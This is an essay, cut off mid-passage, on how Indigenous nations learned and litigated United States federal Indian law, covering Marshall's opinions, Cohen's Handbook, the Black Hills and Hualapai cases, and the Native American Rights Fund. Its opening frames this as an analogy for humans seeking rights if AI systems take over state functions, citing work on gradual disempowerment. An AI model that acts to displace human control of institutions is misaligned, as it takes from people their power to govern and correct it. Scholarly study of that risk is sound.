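# How Indigenous peoples won rights by learning settler law, and whether humans could do the same in AI-run institutions

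## The law that tribes had to learn, and what kept them out of court

During the nineteenth century the United States took most of the land of the Indigenous nations within its borders, through treaties, statutes and war. From the 1960s onward some of those nations, and others in Canada, won back land, fishing rights and recognition of their own governments, much of it in the courts of the countries that had dispossessed them. They had to learn a legal system that outsiders had built largely for themselves, and persuade its judges to rule against its makers. Humans may one day face a similar task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI systems could take over much of the work of states and their laws, which raises the question of whether people could still win rights inside such a system, as tribes did.

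Political scientists call this kind of effort legal mobilization. Frances Zemans defined it broadly in 1983 as turning a want into a demand and asserting it as a right, so a tenant who quotes the lease to a landlord is mobilizing the law. A narrower sense matters more for tribes: a group with little other power uses law and courts to press claims against a stronger one. Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) followed American campaigns for equal pay in jobs of comparable worth. Judges grew hostile to those claims in the 1980s, but McCann found that even unsuccessful lawsuits helped organizers recruit members and put pressure on employers.

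Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* is the standard account of why weaker parties usually lose. Galanter separated "one-shotters," who go to court rarely, from "repeat players," who go all the time. An insurance company, for example, has specialists on hand, knows the court's habits, and drafted the policy in dispute. It can also accept losing a given case, so it settles disputes likely to set a precedent against it and fights those likely to set one in its favor. Over the years, the rules come to favor it. The injured driver on the other side cares only about one case. Galanter thought one-shotters could narrow the gap by organizing into a body that litigates for the long term.

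In disputes over tribal land, the United States was an almost pure example of a repeat player. Its officials drafted the treaties and kept the records, Congress wrote the statutes, and government lawyers defended against every claim. A tribe usually had one major grievance and one chance to argue it.

### Three decisions by John Marshall

Federal Indian law, the body of United States law on relations between tribes, the federal government and the states, grew out of three opinions that Chief Justice John Marshall wrote between 1823 and 1832. John Echohawk, who directed the Native American Rights Fund, a nonprofit law firm for tribes, told the news outlet ICT that these cases and the treaties were the "two main pillars" on which the Fund's lawyers built. That is a fair view from a litigator, but tribes also lost something in each of the three opinions.

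No tribe took part in the first, *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Two sets of white claimants wanted the same land, one through private purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples and the other through a grant from the United States. Marshall ruled for the holders of the federal grant. He reasoned that European discovery had given the discovering nation the sole right to buy Indian land, and that the United States had inherited that right. Tribes could therefore sell only to the United States, and with one buyer they could expect a lower price. Marshall openly acknowledged that the rule rested on conquest, writing that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny." But in the same opinion he called the original inhabitants "rightful occupants of the soil," with a legal claim to keep it. Tribes' lawyers later based the idea of aboriginal title on that passage,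 meaning a people's right to land they occupied before colonization.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee, who had a written constitution and a former United States attorney general as their counsel, asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on them. They sued as a foreign nation because the Constitution lets foreign nations bring a case against a state directly to that court. Chief Justice Marshall agreed that the Cherokee were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself. But he wrote that tribes were "domestic dependent nations" rather than foreign ones, and that their relationship to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction and did not rule on the Cherokee's complaint.

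The Cherokee Nation got a ruling a year later in someone else's case. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living in Cherokee country without a state license. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, and that a nation does not give up self-government by accepting the protection of a stronger one. Georgia ignored the decision.

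### What lawyers made of them

The later cases all draw on a few doctrines that judges developed from these opinions. The most basic is tribal sovereignty, the principle that a tribe's power to govern is older than the United States and does not come from it.

Reserved rights follow from the same idea. In *United States v. Winans* (1905), a fishing case, the Supreme Court described a treaty as a grant of rights from the tribe to the United States, with the tribe keeping whatever it had not given up. A tribe's lawyer can therefore claim a right to hunt or govern that the treaty never mentions, unless the other side can point to a clause that surrenders it.

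Where a treaty does address the issue, courts apply the canons of construction, under which they read treaties as the tribes understood them and resolve doubts in the tribes' favor. Marshall had already read the Cherokee treaties roughly this way in *Worcester*, and the Court stated the rule plainly in *Jones v. Meehan* (1899). The canons are justified because American officials wrote the treaties in English, often for negotiators who could not read it and depended on an interpreter. The canons also made what tribal negotiators understood in, say, 1855 a legal question on which historians, linguists and tribal elders could testify.

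Marshall's comparison of the federal government to a guardian and tribes to its wards produced two further doctrines, which have opposing effects. One is the trust responsibility, the government's legal duty to protect tribal lands and rights. This duty covered money from early on, and a guardian is accountable for losing a ward's money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy of holding payments for ceded land in trust until the government distributed them dates to 1820, and Congress wrote it into law in 1837.

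But a guardian also makes decisions for its ward, and from this idea came plenary power, Congress's power to change or end tribal rights by statute. The leading case is *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). Under an 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, no cession of reservation land was valid unless three-fourths of the adult men signed it. In 1900 Congress opened the reservation to sale anyway, relying on an agreement that too few had signed. The tribes sued, alleging fraud and missing signatures. The Supreme Court considered neither point. It held that Congress could override an Indian treaty, that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that the tribes had to take any complaint to Congress.

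Tribes could therefore use the metaphor to make claims against the government, and the government could use it to get out of its treaties. Learning federal Indian law meant learning which use a court was likely to accept. The field was also large. The Native American Rights Fund describes it as hundreds of treaties and court decisions plus thousands of statutes, regulations and administrative rulings, and recalls that few lawyers in the 1960s knew it existed.

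### Getting to a courtroom

For most of the period between *Worcester* and the Second World War, these arguments were of limited use because tribes could rarely get a judge to hear them. The United States cannot be sued without its consent. Congress had set up a Court of Claims to hear money claims against the government, but in 1863 it barred that court from hearing claims based on Indian treaties. After that, a tribe that wanted to sue over a treaty had to persuade Congress to pass a special act for that tribe alone. Some succeeded after decades of lobbying, but judges often read these acts narrowly.

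Tribes also needed federal permission to hire a lawyer. Under statutes of 1871 and 1872, a contract between a tribe and an attorney over its lands or claims was void unless the Secretary of the Interior and the Commissioner of Indian Affairs approved it. Tribes often wanted to challenge the conduct of these same officials, so the requirement gave one side in a dispute a veto over the other's lawyer. Congress presumably meant to protect tribes from swindlers, who were common. The requirement lasted in some form until 2000.

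Many Native Americans also lacked citizenship and the vote, which hindered litigation because tribes depended on Congress for access to court, and people who couldn't vote had little to offer a congressman. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a man born into a tribe was not a citizen by birth, even though he had left it and settled in Omaha. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, and even then citizenship did not guarantee the vote. In 1928, Arizona's supreme court echoed Marshall's metaphor when it ruled that Indians on reservations were "under guardianship," a status that barred them from voting under the state constitution. It did not reverse itself until 1948.

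Finally, almost no lawyers were Native. As late as the mid-1960s, the country had perhaps a few dozen. Tribes depended on outside lawyers, some of them excellent, but had little means of supervising them.

### The Indian Claims Commission and the Black Hills

In 1946 Congress replaced the special acts with a general forum, the Indian Claims Commission. Tribes had five years to file any grievance that had arisen before the Commission's creation. The grounds for a claim were broad and included a lack of "fair and honorable dealings," which no ordinary court would have recognized as a legal wrong. But the Commission awarded only money, not land. It valued land at the price on the day the government took it, often a century earlier, and added no interest unless the tribe could prove a taking under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.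 After a 1955 Supreme Court decision against the Tlingit of Alaska, tribes could not make that argument for land they held by aboriginal title that Congress had not recognized. The government could also deduct some of what it had spent on the tribe in the meantime, and payment permanently ended the claim.

The Black Hills of South Dakota are the best-known example of this, and the U.S. Supreme Court set out their history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States pledged the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Hills, to the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux, and agreed that no cession would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed it. In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer confirmed that the Hills held gold. The army at first kept prospectors out, but in November 1875 President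 Grant quietly ordered it to stop doing so. Federal commissioners offered $6 million for the Hills, but Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted $70 million. In August 1876 Congress cut off food rations until the Sioux gave up the land. The army had already taken the weapons and horses of those who had surrendered, leaving them no other way to get food. About 10 percent of the men signed, but Congress enacted the "agreement" in February 1877.

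The Sioux needed 43 years to get a special act through Congress, and they filed suit under it in 1923. The Court of Claims dismissed the suit in 1942 as a moral claim outside the Constitution. They tried again before the Claims Commission in 1950 and lost in 1954, then got the case reopened by arguing that their former lawyers had left an inadequate record. In 1974 the Commission found a taking. A year later the Court of Claims wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found, but held that the 1942 dismissal barred the constitutional claim. The Sioux fit Galanter's description of a one-shotter, because one weak lawsuit under a narrow statute nearly ended their case for good.

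Politics saved the claim. In 1978 Congress waived the government's defense that the matter was already closed and told the Court of Claims to look again, an example of the use McCann saw in lost cases. The court ruled for the Sioux in 1979, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1980, with only Justice Rehnquist dissenting from the result.

The ruling did narrow *Lone Wolf*. Government lawyers had asked the justices to presume that Congress acted for the good of the tribe. The Court refused, and approved a test based on evidence. If Congress made a good-faith effort to give a tribe the full value of its land, it was managing the tribe's property as a trustee. Otherwise, it was taking the land and had to pay. Justice Cardozo had drawn the same distinction in an earlier opinion, writing that "spoliation is not management." Rations conditional on surrender were plainly not an attempt to pay a fair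 price. But the justices left intact Congress's power to take the land, so the case could not return the Hills themselves.

The size of the award depended heavily on the rules about interest. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) records a judgment of $17,553,484, with 5 percent annual interest from February 28, 1877, on all but $450,000, which was for gold that trespassers had dug out before that date. Simple interest over 103 years brings the total to about $106 million. Annual compounding at the same rate would have brought it to around $2.6 billion. The government claimed to have spent at least $43 million on rations since 1877, which was more than twice the award without interest and would have wiped it out if Congress had not barred the government in 1974 from deducting food.

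The Sioux tribes had sued for compensation, but they refused the money because they saw accepting it as selling the Hills, which many Lakota regard as the place their people came from. In 1980 Mario Gonzalez, an attorney for the Oglala Sioux Tribe, sued to stop the payment (Nauman, *Black Hills still not for sale*), and the Interior Department has held the money in trust ever since. The tribes have refused it even though they need it. PBS (2011) reported unemployment above 80 percent on the Pine Ridge Reservation, home of the Oglala, when the fund stood at $1.3 billion. Some tribal members did want the money, and nineteen of them, from eight tribes, sued in 2009 to force a distribution. *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed* (Red Lodge, 2011) reported that the case had failed.

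The fund's current size is not public. When a CNN reporter requested the balance in 2025, the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected that disclosure would increase pressure to pay the money out and weaken its bargaining position in business dealings. Nauman reports speculation that the fund exceeds $1 billion, while Amelia Schafer, reporting for ICT, gives more than $2 billion. The higher figure is plausible, since $1.3 billion in 2011 would have needed to grow only about 3.4 percent a year to pass $2 billion by 2024. Some estimates may also include a separate award of almost $44 million for other Sioux land. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Award For Sioux Lands Is Not Settlement Of Black Hills Claim* (1978) distinguishes the two. By comparison, all tribal trust accounts together held about $7.2 billion, according to the Bureau of Trust Funds Administration's *2026 Budget Justification* (2025).

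The effort has since moved back to Congress. *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* (Perez, 2026) reported that by June 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota had voted to develop a bill returning federal land in the Black Hills. Native News Online puts the area at roughly 1.2 million acres. The draft leaves private land alone and, according to *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation*, by the Indigenous advocacy group NDN Collective, does not settle the claims under the 1868 treaty. Not every Lakota body supports the plan. Philimon Two Eagle, director of the Sicangu Treaty Council, told Schafer of an earlier draft that Congress was certain to change any bill it received, and that only a new treaty could alter the old one. Under *Lone Wolf*, however, Congress can override a treaty by passing a law.

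## Felix Cohen's Handbook and the study of treaties

In the early 1930s, no single book explained what powers a tribe had under American law. The law was spread across a century and a half of documents, and most of the officials who ran the reservations had probably never read them. Felix Cohen, a lawyer in his twenties with a doctorate in philosophy, joined the Interior Department's legal office in 1933 to help draft a new Indian policy for Franklin Roosevelt's administration.

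The result was the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which ended the practice of dividing reservations into private plots and encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions. The University of Alaska Fairbanks describes Cohen as the act's primary legal architect. The act let tribes keep the powers they held under "existing law" but did not list them. Nathan Margold, Interior's chief lawyer, listed them on October 25, 1934, in an opinion titled "Powers of Indian Tribes." A tribe could choose its own form of government, decide who its members were, regulate marriage and inheritance, levy taxes, control property and run courts. Margold signed the opinion, but Cohen probably wrote it, according to *Felix S. Cohen's Handbook of Federal Indian Law, 1982 ed* (Barsh 1982), a review of a later edition of Cohen's book.

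In 1939 Cohen took charge of a survey of federal Indian law run jointly by the Interior and Justice Departments. His staff filled 46 volumes with treaties, statutes and rulings. Justice soon withdrew. By the fall of 1940 more than 100 tribes had claims pending against the United States, and Justice had to defend those suits, so its lawyers had little reason to want a clear guide to the tribes' rights. Anti-Semitism toward Cohen, who was Jewish, seems to have played a part too.

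The Interior Department finished the work alone. It printed Cohen's *Handbook of Federal Indian Law* (1940) in a temporary edition, with citations to the laws affecting each tribe, and published the regular edition in 1941. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in the foreword that "Ignorance of one's legal rights is always the handmaid of despotism," which ICT's *Felix Cohen's Handbook of Federal Indian Law essential for all libraries* quotes as the book's purpose. The book was officially a manual for government employees, but according to Barsh, lawyers read it instead of the cases, and judges copied it into their opinions.

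### Powers that Congress never granted

Most of the book is reference material, but the seventh chapter, *The Scope of Tribal Self-Government*, contains an argument that tribes have relied on ever since. Cohen took much of it from the 1934 opinion. He began with Marshall's description of tribes in *Worcester* as "distinct, independent, political communities," and inferred that a tribe starts out with all the powers of any sovereign state. He argued that conquest brought the tribe under the authority of Congress and ended its external powers, such as making treaties with foreign countries, but not its power over its own affairs. Treaties and acts of Congress could reduce that power, but only expressly, and judges were not to read a doubtful statute as doing so. Cohen concluded that "What is not expressly limited remains within the domain of tribal sovereignty."

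In Cohen's view, tribes' powers were inherent, not granted by Congress, so a tribal council needed no statute to tax a trader. A trader who objected had to find a statute forbidding the tax. Cohen's example was *Buster v. Wright*, in which the Creek Nation charged outsiders a fee to do business within its borders. The Attorney General had advised that the fee was legal, and Cohen wrote that nobody had ever successfully disputed a tribe's inherent power to tax.

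Cohen's best evidence was *Talton v. Mayes* (1896). Cherokee law let a grand jury of five people bring criminal charges, and a defendant argued that such a small grand jury violated the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court reasoned that the amendment would limit the Cherokee Nation's power to try him only if that power came from the Constitution. The amendment did not apply, because the Cherokee had governed themselves before the Constitution existed.

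That reasoning leaves individual tribal members at risk of abuse by governments that the Bill of Rights does not bind. Cohen argued that tribes should write similar protections into their own constitutions, as the Blackfeet and 21 other tribes had done by June 1940.

Cohen also discussed *Ex parte Crow Dog* (1883), in which the Supreme Court held that no federal court could try one Sioux man for killing another on a reservation. Congress responded two years later by making murder and several other crimes on reservations federal offenses. The ruling and the statute both fit Cohen's account, because the tribe had sole authority over the crime until Congress expressly intervened.

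Cohen's account is weakest on conquest, which he used to explain why Congress could limit tribal powers. That explanation left plenary power intact. Barsh traces the idea to a British ruling of 1774 on the status of conquered peoples, and argues that the Handbook did much to establish plenary power in American law. That probably overstates Cohen's part, since the Supreme Court had already upheld the power in *Lone Wolf* in 1903. But a lawyer who read Cohen instead of the cases would have learned to treat it as settled.

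### The Hualapai land case

The year the Handbook came out, Cohen was also working on a lawsuit over land in northwestern Arizona. The Hualapai had lived south of the Grand Canyon since long before the United States acquired the region from Mexico in 1848. In 1866 Congress granted a railroad alternate sections of public land along its route. A condition of the grant was that the government would end any Indian title there only by the Indians' "voluntary cession." President Arthur created the Hualapai reservation in 1883. The railroad, later part of the Santa Fe system, claimed much of the reservation, including its main water source, Peach Springs, and charged the Hualapai for the water.

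Fred Mahone did the most to turn this grievance into a legal claim. He was a Hualapai who had gone to a government boarding school in Oklahoma and served in France in the First World War. *The Birth of an Activist* (McMillen, 2003) follows his early career. In 1918, from an army base in Michigan, Mahone sent the Commissioner of Indian Affairs an eighteen-page plan for Hualapai self-government. In 1921 he founded a tribal association modeled on a radical group he had joined in California. The Commissioner told him that he had no lawful authority to lead it, and the reservation's superintendent asked for a Secret Service agent to spy on him.

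Mahone had weak hereditary claims to leadership, and some Hualapai resented him. But he could write English, which most elders could not, and several elders backed him. In 1922 he and Steve Leve Leve, the tribe's official leader, sent Washington a petition with about a hundred signatures and thumbprints, demanding to know how the railroad had acquired Hualapai land. They also hired their own Washington attorney, bypassing the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

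In BackStory's *Nothing But the Truth*, McMillen describes how Mahone then gathered evidence by interviewing Hualapai elders and a dozen white settlers who remembered the region from the nineteenth century, and by photographing graves and farms. The railroad maintained that it had bought the spring from two settlers, but both men denied it and told investigators that the land had always been Hualapai.

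For years this made little difference, because the government, which was supposed to act for the tribe, mostly sided with the railroad. In 1925 the Justice Department ordered a suit over Peach Springs while Interior was asking Congress to split the reservation and give the railroad the half with the spring. Federal attorneys even passed confidential information to the railroad, according to Arnold's review of *Making Indian Law*, McMillen's book on the case. The policy changed only after 1933, when Roosevelt appointed reformers to run Interior. In August 1937 the United States, as the tribe's guardian, sued the railroad.

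The railroad asked the judge to dismiss the case without a trial, arguing that the Hualapai were commonly known to have been wanderers with no territory of their own. The judge agreed in 1939. He took "judicial notice" of the railroad's version of events, accepting it as too well known to need proof, and wrote that no evidence could change the result. An appeals court affirmed. The Federal Judicial Center's *United States v. Santa Fe Pacific R. Co* attributes some of the government's hesitation to a conflict of interest, since any rule that helped the Hualapai could also help tribes that were suing the United States. Norman Littell, the Justice Department official who filed the appeal, left much of the evidence out of his brief. The department eventually handed the case to the Interior Department, where Margold and Cohen prepared it for the Supreme Court with two outside lawyers.

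In *United States v. Santa Fe Pacific Railroad Co.* (1941), Justice Douglas wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that a tribe had title to land if it could show that the land was its ancestral home, a "definable territory" that it alone had occupied. The tribe did not need a treaty or a statute, or to have farmed the land. Courts were to decide occupancy on the evidence, like any other question of fact. The justices also held that the army's removal of the Hualapai to a reservation on the Colorado River in 1874 had not ended their title, because Congress had not ordered the removal and a forced move is not a voluntary cession.

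But Douglas also ruled that the Hualapai had given up all their land outside the 1883 reservation by asking for the reservation and accepting it. *Making Indian Law* (Fletcher, 2007), another review of the book, puts the reservation at about a third of their original territory. Congress also kept the power to end Indian title, even "by the sword," without having to justify itself in court.

Arnold credits the Court with accepting oral history as evidence of title, which goes further than the ruling did. The justices sent the question of occupancy back to the lower courts, and the railroad settled in 1947 before any judge had weighed Mahone's witnesses. The Hualapai got most of the land they claimed within the reservation. Douglas did, however, compare a tribal member's 1931 testimony about a council held fifty years earlier with the army's written record of the meeting, and noted in a footnote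 that the two were strikingly close. Tribes have relied on such testimony in many cases since, including the Washington fishing case, which was about what a treaty meant.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Felix Cohen* (2010) announced a lecture whose title called Cohen the "Father of Federal Indian Law." The Hualapai case only partly supports that description. The tribe had made its claim and hired a lawyer when Cohen was still a teenager, and McMillen told BackStory that Cohen "picked up where Mahone left off." But the claim got nowhere until officials in Washington supported it. The United States brought the suit, and none of the lawyers who argued it was Hualapai. Outsiders supplied the legal theory and the access to court, while the Hualapai supplied the claim and much of the proof. Similarly, Cohen could cite a Cherokee grand jury and a Creek tax as precedents in the Handbook because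 the Cherokee and the Creek had written and enforced those laws.

Mahone doubted that the tribe should have had to argue on these terms. In 1942 he wrote to Cohen that the old Hualapai laws, though made only "in mouth words," were as powerful as the white man's. He asked what Americans would think if the Hualapai crossed the ocean, announced that they had discovered a new country, and put up notices claiming the water.

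### The rewritten edition and the recovery of the original

In the 1950s Congress adopted a policy called termination, which ended the legal status of many tribes and the federal trust over their land. The Handbook, a government manual that described tribes as sovereigns, was now an embarrassment, and in 1958 the Interior Department published a rewritten version that emphasized plenary power and played down tribal sovereignty. Philip S. "Sam" Deloria, who directed the American Indian Law Center in New Mexico, found that it tended to treat tribes as "thorns in the side of the American system of government," according to ICT. The new version had the same authority as the old one, and a lawyer using it might not have known what had been left out.

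After termination lost support, Congress ordered a new revision of Cohen's *Handbook of Federal Indian Law* in the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968. The University of New Mexico Press reprinted the original in 1971, before the revision appeared.

The Supreme Court returned to Cohen's original text in *United States v. Wheeler* (1978). Anthony Wheeler, a Navajo man, had pleaded guilty in tribal court to two minor offenses, and more than a year later a federal grand jury indicted him for statutory rape over the same incident. The Constitution forbids trying a person twice for one offense, but two separate sovereigns may each prosecute him. The outcome therefore depended on the source of the Navajo Nation's power to punish its members. If Congress had delegated that power, both prosecutions came from a single sovereign and the federal one was barred. The Court quoted Cohen's statement that tribal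 powers are "inherent powers of a limited sovereignty which has never been extinguished," and let the federal prosecution go ahead. This upheld the tribes' best argument, though it hurt a Navajo defendant. The Court later used similar reasoning about reservation land in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), holding that the Creek reservation still existed because Congress had never clearly ended it.

But *Wheeler* also weakened Cohen's rule that only an express act could take a power away from a tribe. The justices wrote that tribes could lose powers by implication, simply because they were dependent on the United States. Two weeks earlier, in *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe*, the Court had relied on that reasoning to hold that tribes could not prosecute non-Indians, although no statute prohibited it.

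The official revision appeared in 1982. An Interior task force had worked on it from 1971 until the department disbanded the group in 1975, and Deloria's center then took over. The editing cost $271,000 in total. The editors restored Cohen's account of inherent sovereignty, but Barsh complained that they presented the implied loss of tribal powers as if it had always been part of the law. He expected judges to cite the book for that doctrine and ignore its advice to apply it sparingly.

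Judges continued to use the book selectively. ICT reports that in *Nevada v. Hicks* (2001), which limited tribal courts' power over state officials, the majority cited the 1958 version and the dissent cited Cohen's. Nell Jessup Newton, a law professor, led a large group of scholars who produced new editions in 2005 and 2012. *Cohen's Handbook of Federal Indian Law* (2012) added subjects such as casino gaming. The current edition dates from 2024.

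### Vine Deloria Jr. and the treaties

Sam Deloria's brother Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, thought the treaties themselves offered tribes a better foundation than the doctrines judges had built on them. In the mid-1960s he ran the National Congress of American Indians, the main organization of tribal governments, and then went to law school because he believed tribes needed their own lawyers.

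Deloria's *Behind the Trail of Broken Treaties* (1974) took its title from a protest caravan that had traveled to Washington in 1972. The caravan's leaders wanted the United States to start making treaties with tribes again, which Congress had stopped doing in 1871. Most officials regarded this as fantasy, but Deloria argued that it was reasonable. He wrote that the United States had dealt with tribes as nations by signing treaties with them, and that they remained nations under its protection. He also argued that tribes were not too small, since several independent countries had less land or fewer people than the larger reservations. He proposed that tribes become something like protectorates, governing themselves under treaties that Congress could not rewrite alone.

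Cohen had explained Congress's power by conquest, but Deloria asked what each tribe had agreed to. The treaty texts give him some support. Barsh, who made a related argument from international law, read eighteen treaties from the Pacific Northwest and found that sixteen of the tribes had acknowledged being subject to the United States government, but only four had promised to obey any laws it might make. American courts still follow *Lone Wolf*, however, and Congress has not resumed treaty-making.

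Deloria nevertheless credited the Interior Department's lawyers. In *The Nations Within* (1984), he and the political scientist Clifford Lytle traced modern tribal sovereignty to the 1934 opinion, but they thought the self-government it protected fell well short of the nationhood tribes once had.

The standard collection of treaties, which Charles Kappler compiled for the Senate in the early 1900s, consists mainly of those the Senate ratified. Deloria and the anthropologist Raymond DeMallie later published *Documents of American Indian Diplomacy* (1999), two volumes that add treaties the Senate rejected, agreements negotiated after 1871, and treaties that tribes made with the Republic of Texas, the Confederacy and railroad companies. A rejected treaty has no force in an American court, but it can still help a historian show what a tribe believed it was giving up, which counts under the canons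 of construction.

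## Training Native lawyers and founding the Native American Rights Fund

When Vine Deloria Jr. decided that tribes needed their own lawyers, the main arguments for tribal rights were already in print, but very few Native people were qualified to make them in court. In the fall of 1966 Tom Christopher, dean of the University of New Mexico's law school, asked a visiting professor named Fred Hart to address the shortage. They surveyed the profession and found fewer than 25 Native lawyers and about 15 Native law students in the country, according to Sam Deloria's *The American Indian Law Center* (1994). In 1971 Deloria, Vine's brother, took over the program that Hart had designed.

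### The summer program in New Mexico

Hart taught commercial law in Boston, and at first he turned the job down because he knew nothing about Indian affairs. His wife, Joan, told him that was a reason to take it. Experts in Indian education then warned him that law school would shock Native students so much that he would need social workers, psychiatrists and anthropologists on hand. He ignored them and designed an eight-week imitation of the first semester of law school, in which students briefed cases, used the law library and got used to a professor questioning them in front of a class. The program opened in 1967 with money from the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. Students who did well went on to law schools around the country with scholarships. *Opportunities in Law for American Indian Students* (1968), the program's announcement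 for that year, offered about 15 places with tuition, travel and books paid.

The biggest obstacle was admission. Law schools chose students mainly by grades and test scores, and many Native applicants had gone to poor schools. The summer session let admissions officers also consider how well applicants had done at legal work. But law schools had to trust the program's recommendations, so in the early years the staff refused to recommend students they expected to fail, even though funders tended to count placements. The staff sometimes misjudged people. Sam Deloria recalled students who seemed to have no chance but got into law school anyway and had productive careers.

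Hart also decided not to train activists. He thought the program should get Native students through law school and let them decide whether to work for their tribes or just make a living. Many chose Indian affairs, and they already knew each other from the summer session. A student who was the only Native person at a law school could call friends from the session. Deloria compared the program's role among Native lawyers to that of a state law school among a state's lawyers.

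The program's funding was insecure. The Bureau of Indian Affairs took over the cost in 1971, but no administration ever put the program in its formal budget. In 1986 Ross Swimmer, a Cherokee lawyer who was then the Interior Department's assistant secretary for Indian affairs, cut off the funding. Kevin Gover, a Pawnee and Comanche lawyer who had attended the program in 1978, lobbied Congress as a volunteer, along with his law firm, and Congress restored the summer session but not the scholarships.

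By 1993 there were about 1,500 Native lawyers, and the program had helped well over half of them. ICT's *AILC program jumpstarted Indian lawyer boom* later put the total above 3,000. The American Bar Association reported that Native people made up 0.5 percent of the country's 1.3 million active lawyers in 2022, or roughly 6,500 people. The share was 0.6 percent a decade earlier, so growth seems to have stalled. Native Americans are between 1 and 3 percent of the population, depending on whether the count includes people who also report another race. The figures for lawyers are also uncertain. Deloria complained in 1994 that some law schools accepted anyone who claimed to be Indian, including people with little connection to a tribe.

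He also thought the program's success, by drawing many of the best Native students of their generation into law, had probably delayed Native people's entry into other professions that tribes needed.

### From California to Boulder

John Echohawk, a Pawnee, was the program's first graduate, finishing law school in 1970. In *A Trailblazer for Tribal Sovereignty*, a profile by NRDC, the environmental group on whose board he sits, he recalled knowing little about federal Indian law before he studied it. He and his classmates were not sure their tribal leaders knew about it either.

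The War on Poverty had meanwhile paid for legal aid offices on or near many reservations. Their lawyers expected the usual problems of poor clients, but many of the cases depended on the law of treaties and trust land. One client's case could therefore set a rule for every tribe, and a local office might lose or drop it for lack of money. In 1970 one of these programs, California Indian Legal Services, used a Ford Foundation grant to start a pilot project for Native clients nationwide, called the Native American Rights Fund. Echohawk joined that August.

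The Fund separated from its parent in 1971, incorporated with an all-Native board and moved to Boulder, Colorado, to be closer to the middle of the country. It began with three lawyers and within a few years had a full-time staff of forty, including fifteen lawyers. David Getches, its first director, was not Native. According to the Native American Rights Fund, Echohawk has been executive director since 1977.

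The Carnegie Corporation paid to start the National Indian Law Library at the Fund's Boulder office. The Fund gives the starting year as 1971 in its own history and 1972 in a tax filing. Federal agencies had always had their own files, and the Fund's lawyers needed an equivalent. The library is open to the public, and its weekly bulletin of new cases and statutes has more than 8,700 subscribers. A tribe's lawyer in a small town can now learn that a court elsewhere has just decided the same question.

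### Choosing cases

The Fund chooses cases for their breadth and the precedents they might set. Its first board adopted five priorities, which the staff still use: preserving tribes, protecting their natural resources, promoting human rights, holding governments accountable and developing Indian law. Clients pay what they can, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *Celebrating 25 Years of the Tribal Supreme Court Project* (2026).

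This is close to Galanter's remedy for one-shotters, and an Alaskan case shows the difference it makes. In *Simmonds v. Parks* (2014), the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled that state courts had to honor a child-welfare order from the tribal court of Minto, a small village. The ruling ended the matter for Minto, but the Fund kept watching for similar disputes, which no single village would have had a reason to do. According to the Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), its lawyers have recently seen more challenges to tribal court orders. They helped a tribe's lawyers with at least one, which settled after reaching the Alaska Supreme Court. They also noticed that a petition to the U.S. Supreme Court from Minnesota relied heavily on *Parks* to argue that the justices should take up the question.

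The Fund is only partly comparable to Galanter's insurance company, however, because a lawyer cannot ethically sacrifice one client's case for the sake of later ones, and the tribe decides whether to settle. The Fund therefore has most of its strategic freedom when it decides whether to take a case. It also can't stop a tribe with another lawyer from bringing a weak case and setting a bad precedent for everyone.

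In its early years, the Native American Rights Fund helped win the Washington treaty fishing case and the Maine land claims. According to the Fund, federal judges became less receptive to tribes from the mid-1980s, and its lawyers now look harder for settlements.

### The Menominee campaign

The Menominee needed a different approach, because Congress had caused the harm and no court was likely to undo it. In the early 1950s this Wisconsin tribe owned a forest, a sawmill and a hospital, had more than $10 million in the U.S. Treasury and paid for almost all its own services. Its apparent prosperity made it an early target for termination. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah came to the reservation to press for termination, and many members thought accepting it was the only way to receive $1,500 each of the tribe's own money. Members approved it in principle by 169 votes to 5, with a turnout that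 the Menominee Indian Tribe puts at about 5 percent of its 3,200 members. The tribe soon voted to reject termination, but Watkins kept telling Congress that the Menominee had consented. Congress passed the Termination Act in 1954, and it took effect in 1961.

Herzberg (1978) described in *The Menominee Indians* how termination removed the exemptions from taxes and state licensing that the tribe's businesses had depended on. Members spent more than $300,000 renovating the hospital to meet state standards, then had to close it when the Interior Department refused to pay for the last $50,000 of repairs. Tuberculosis broke out soon afterward. The mill lost money and laid people off, and by 1972 the cash reserve was down to $58,795.

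The land and the mill went to a new company, Menominee Enterprises. Each member got shares, but a small group of trustees held the voting power. Members could vote only on who the trustees were and, later, on whether to keep the trust. A Milwaukee bank had great influence in these votes because it voted the shares of children and of adults whom officials had classed as incompetent, which at the start made up nearly 41 percent of the total. The company then dammed and flooded small lakes to make a large one and sold lots around it to outsiders for vacation homes.

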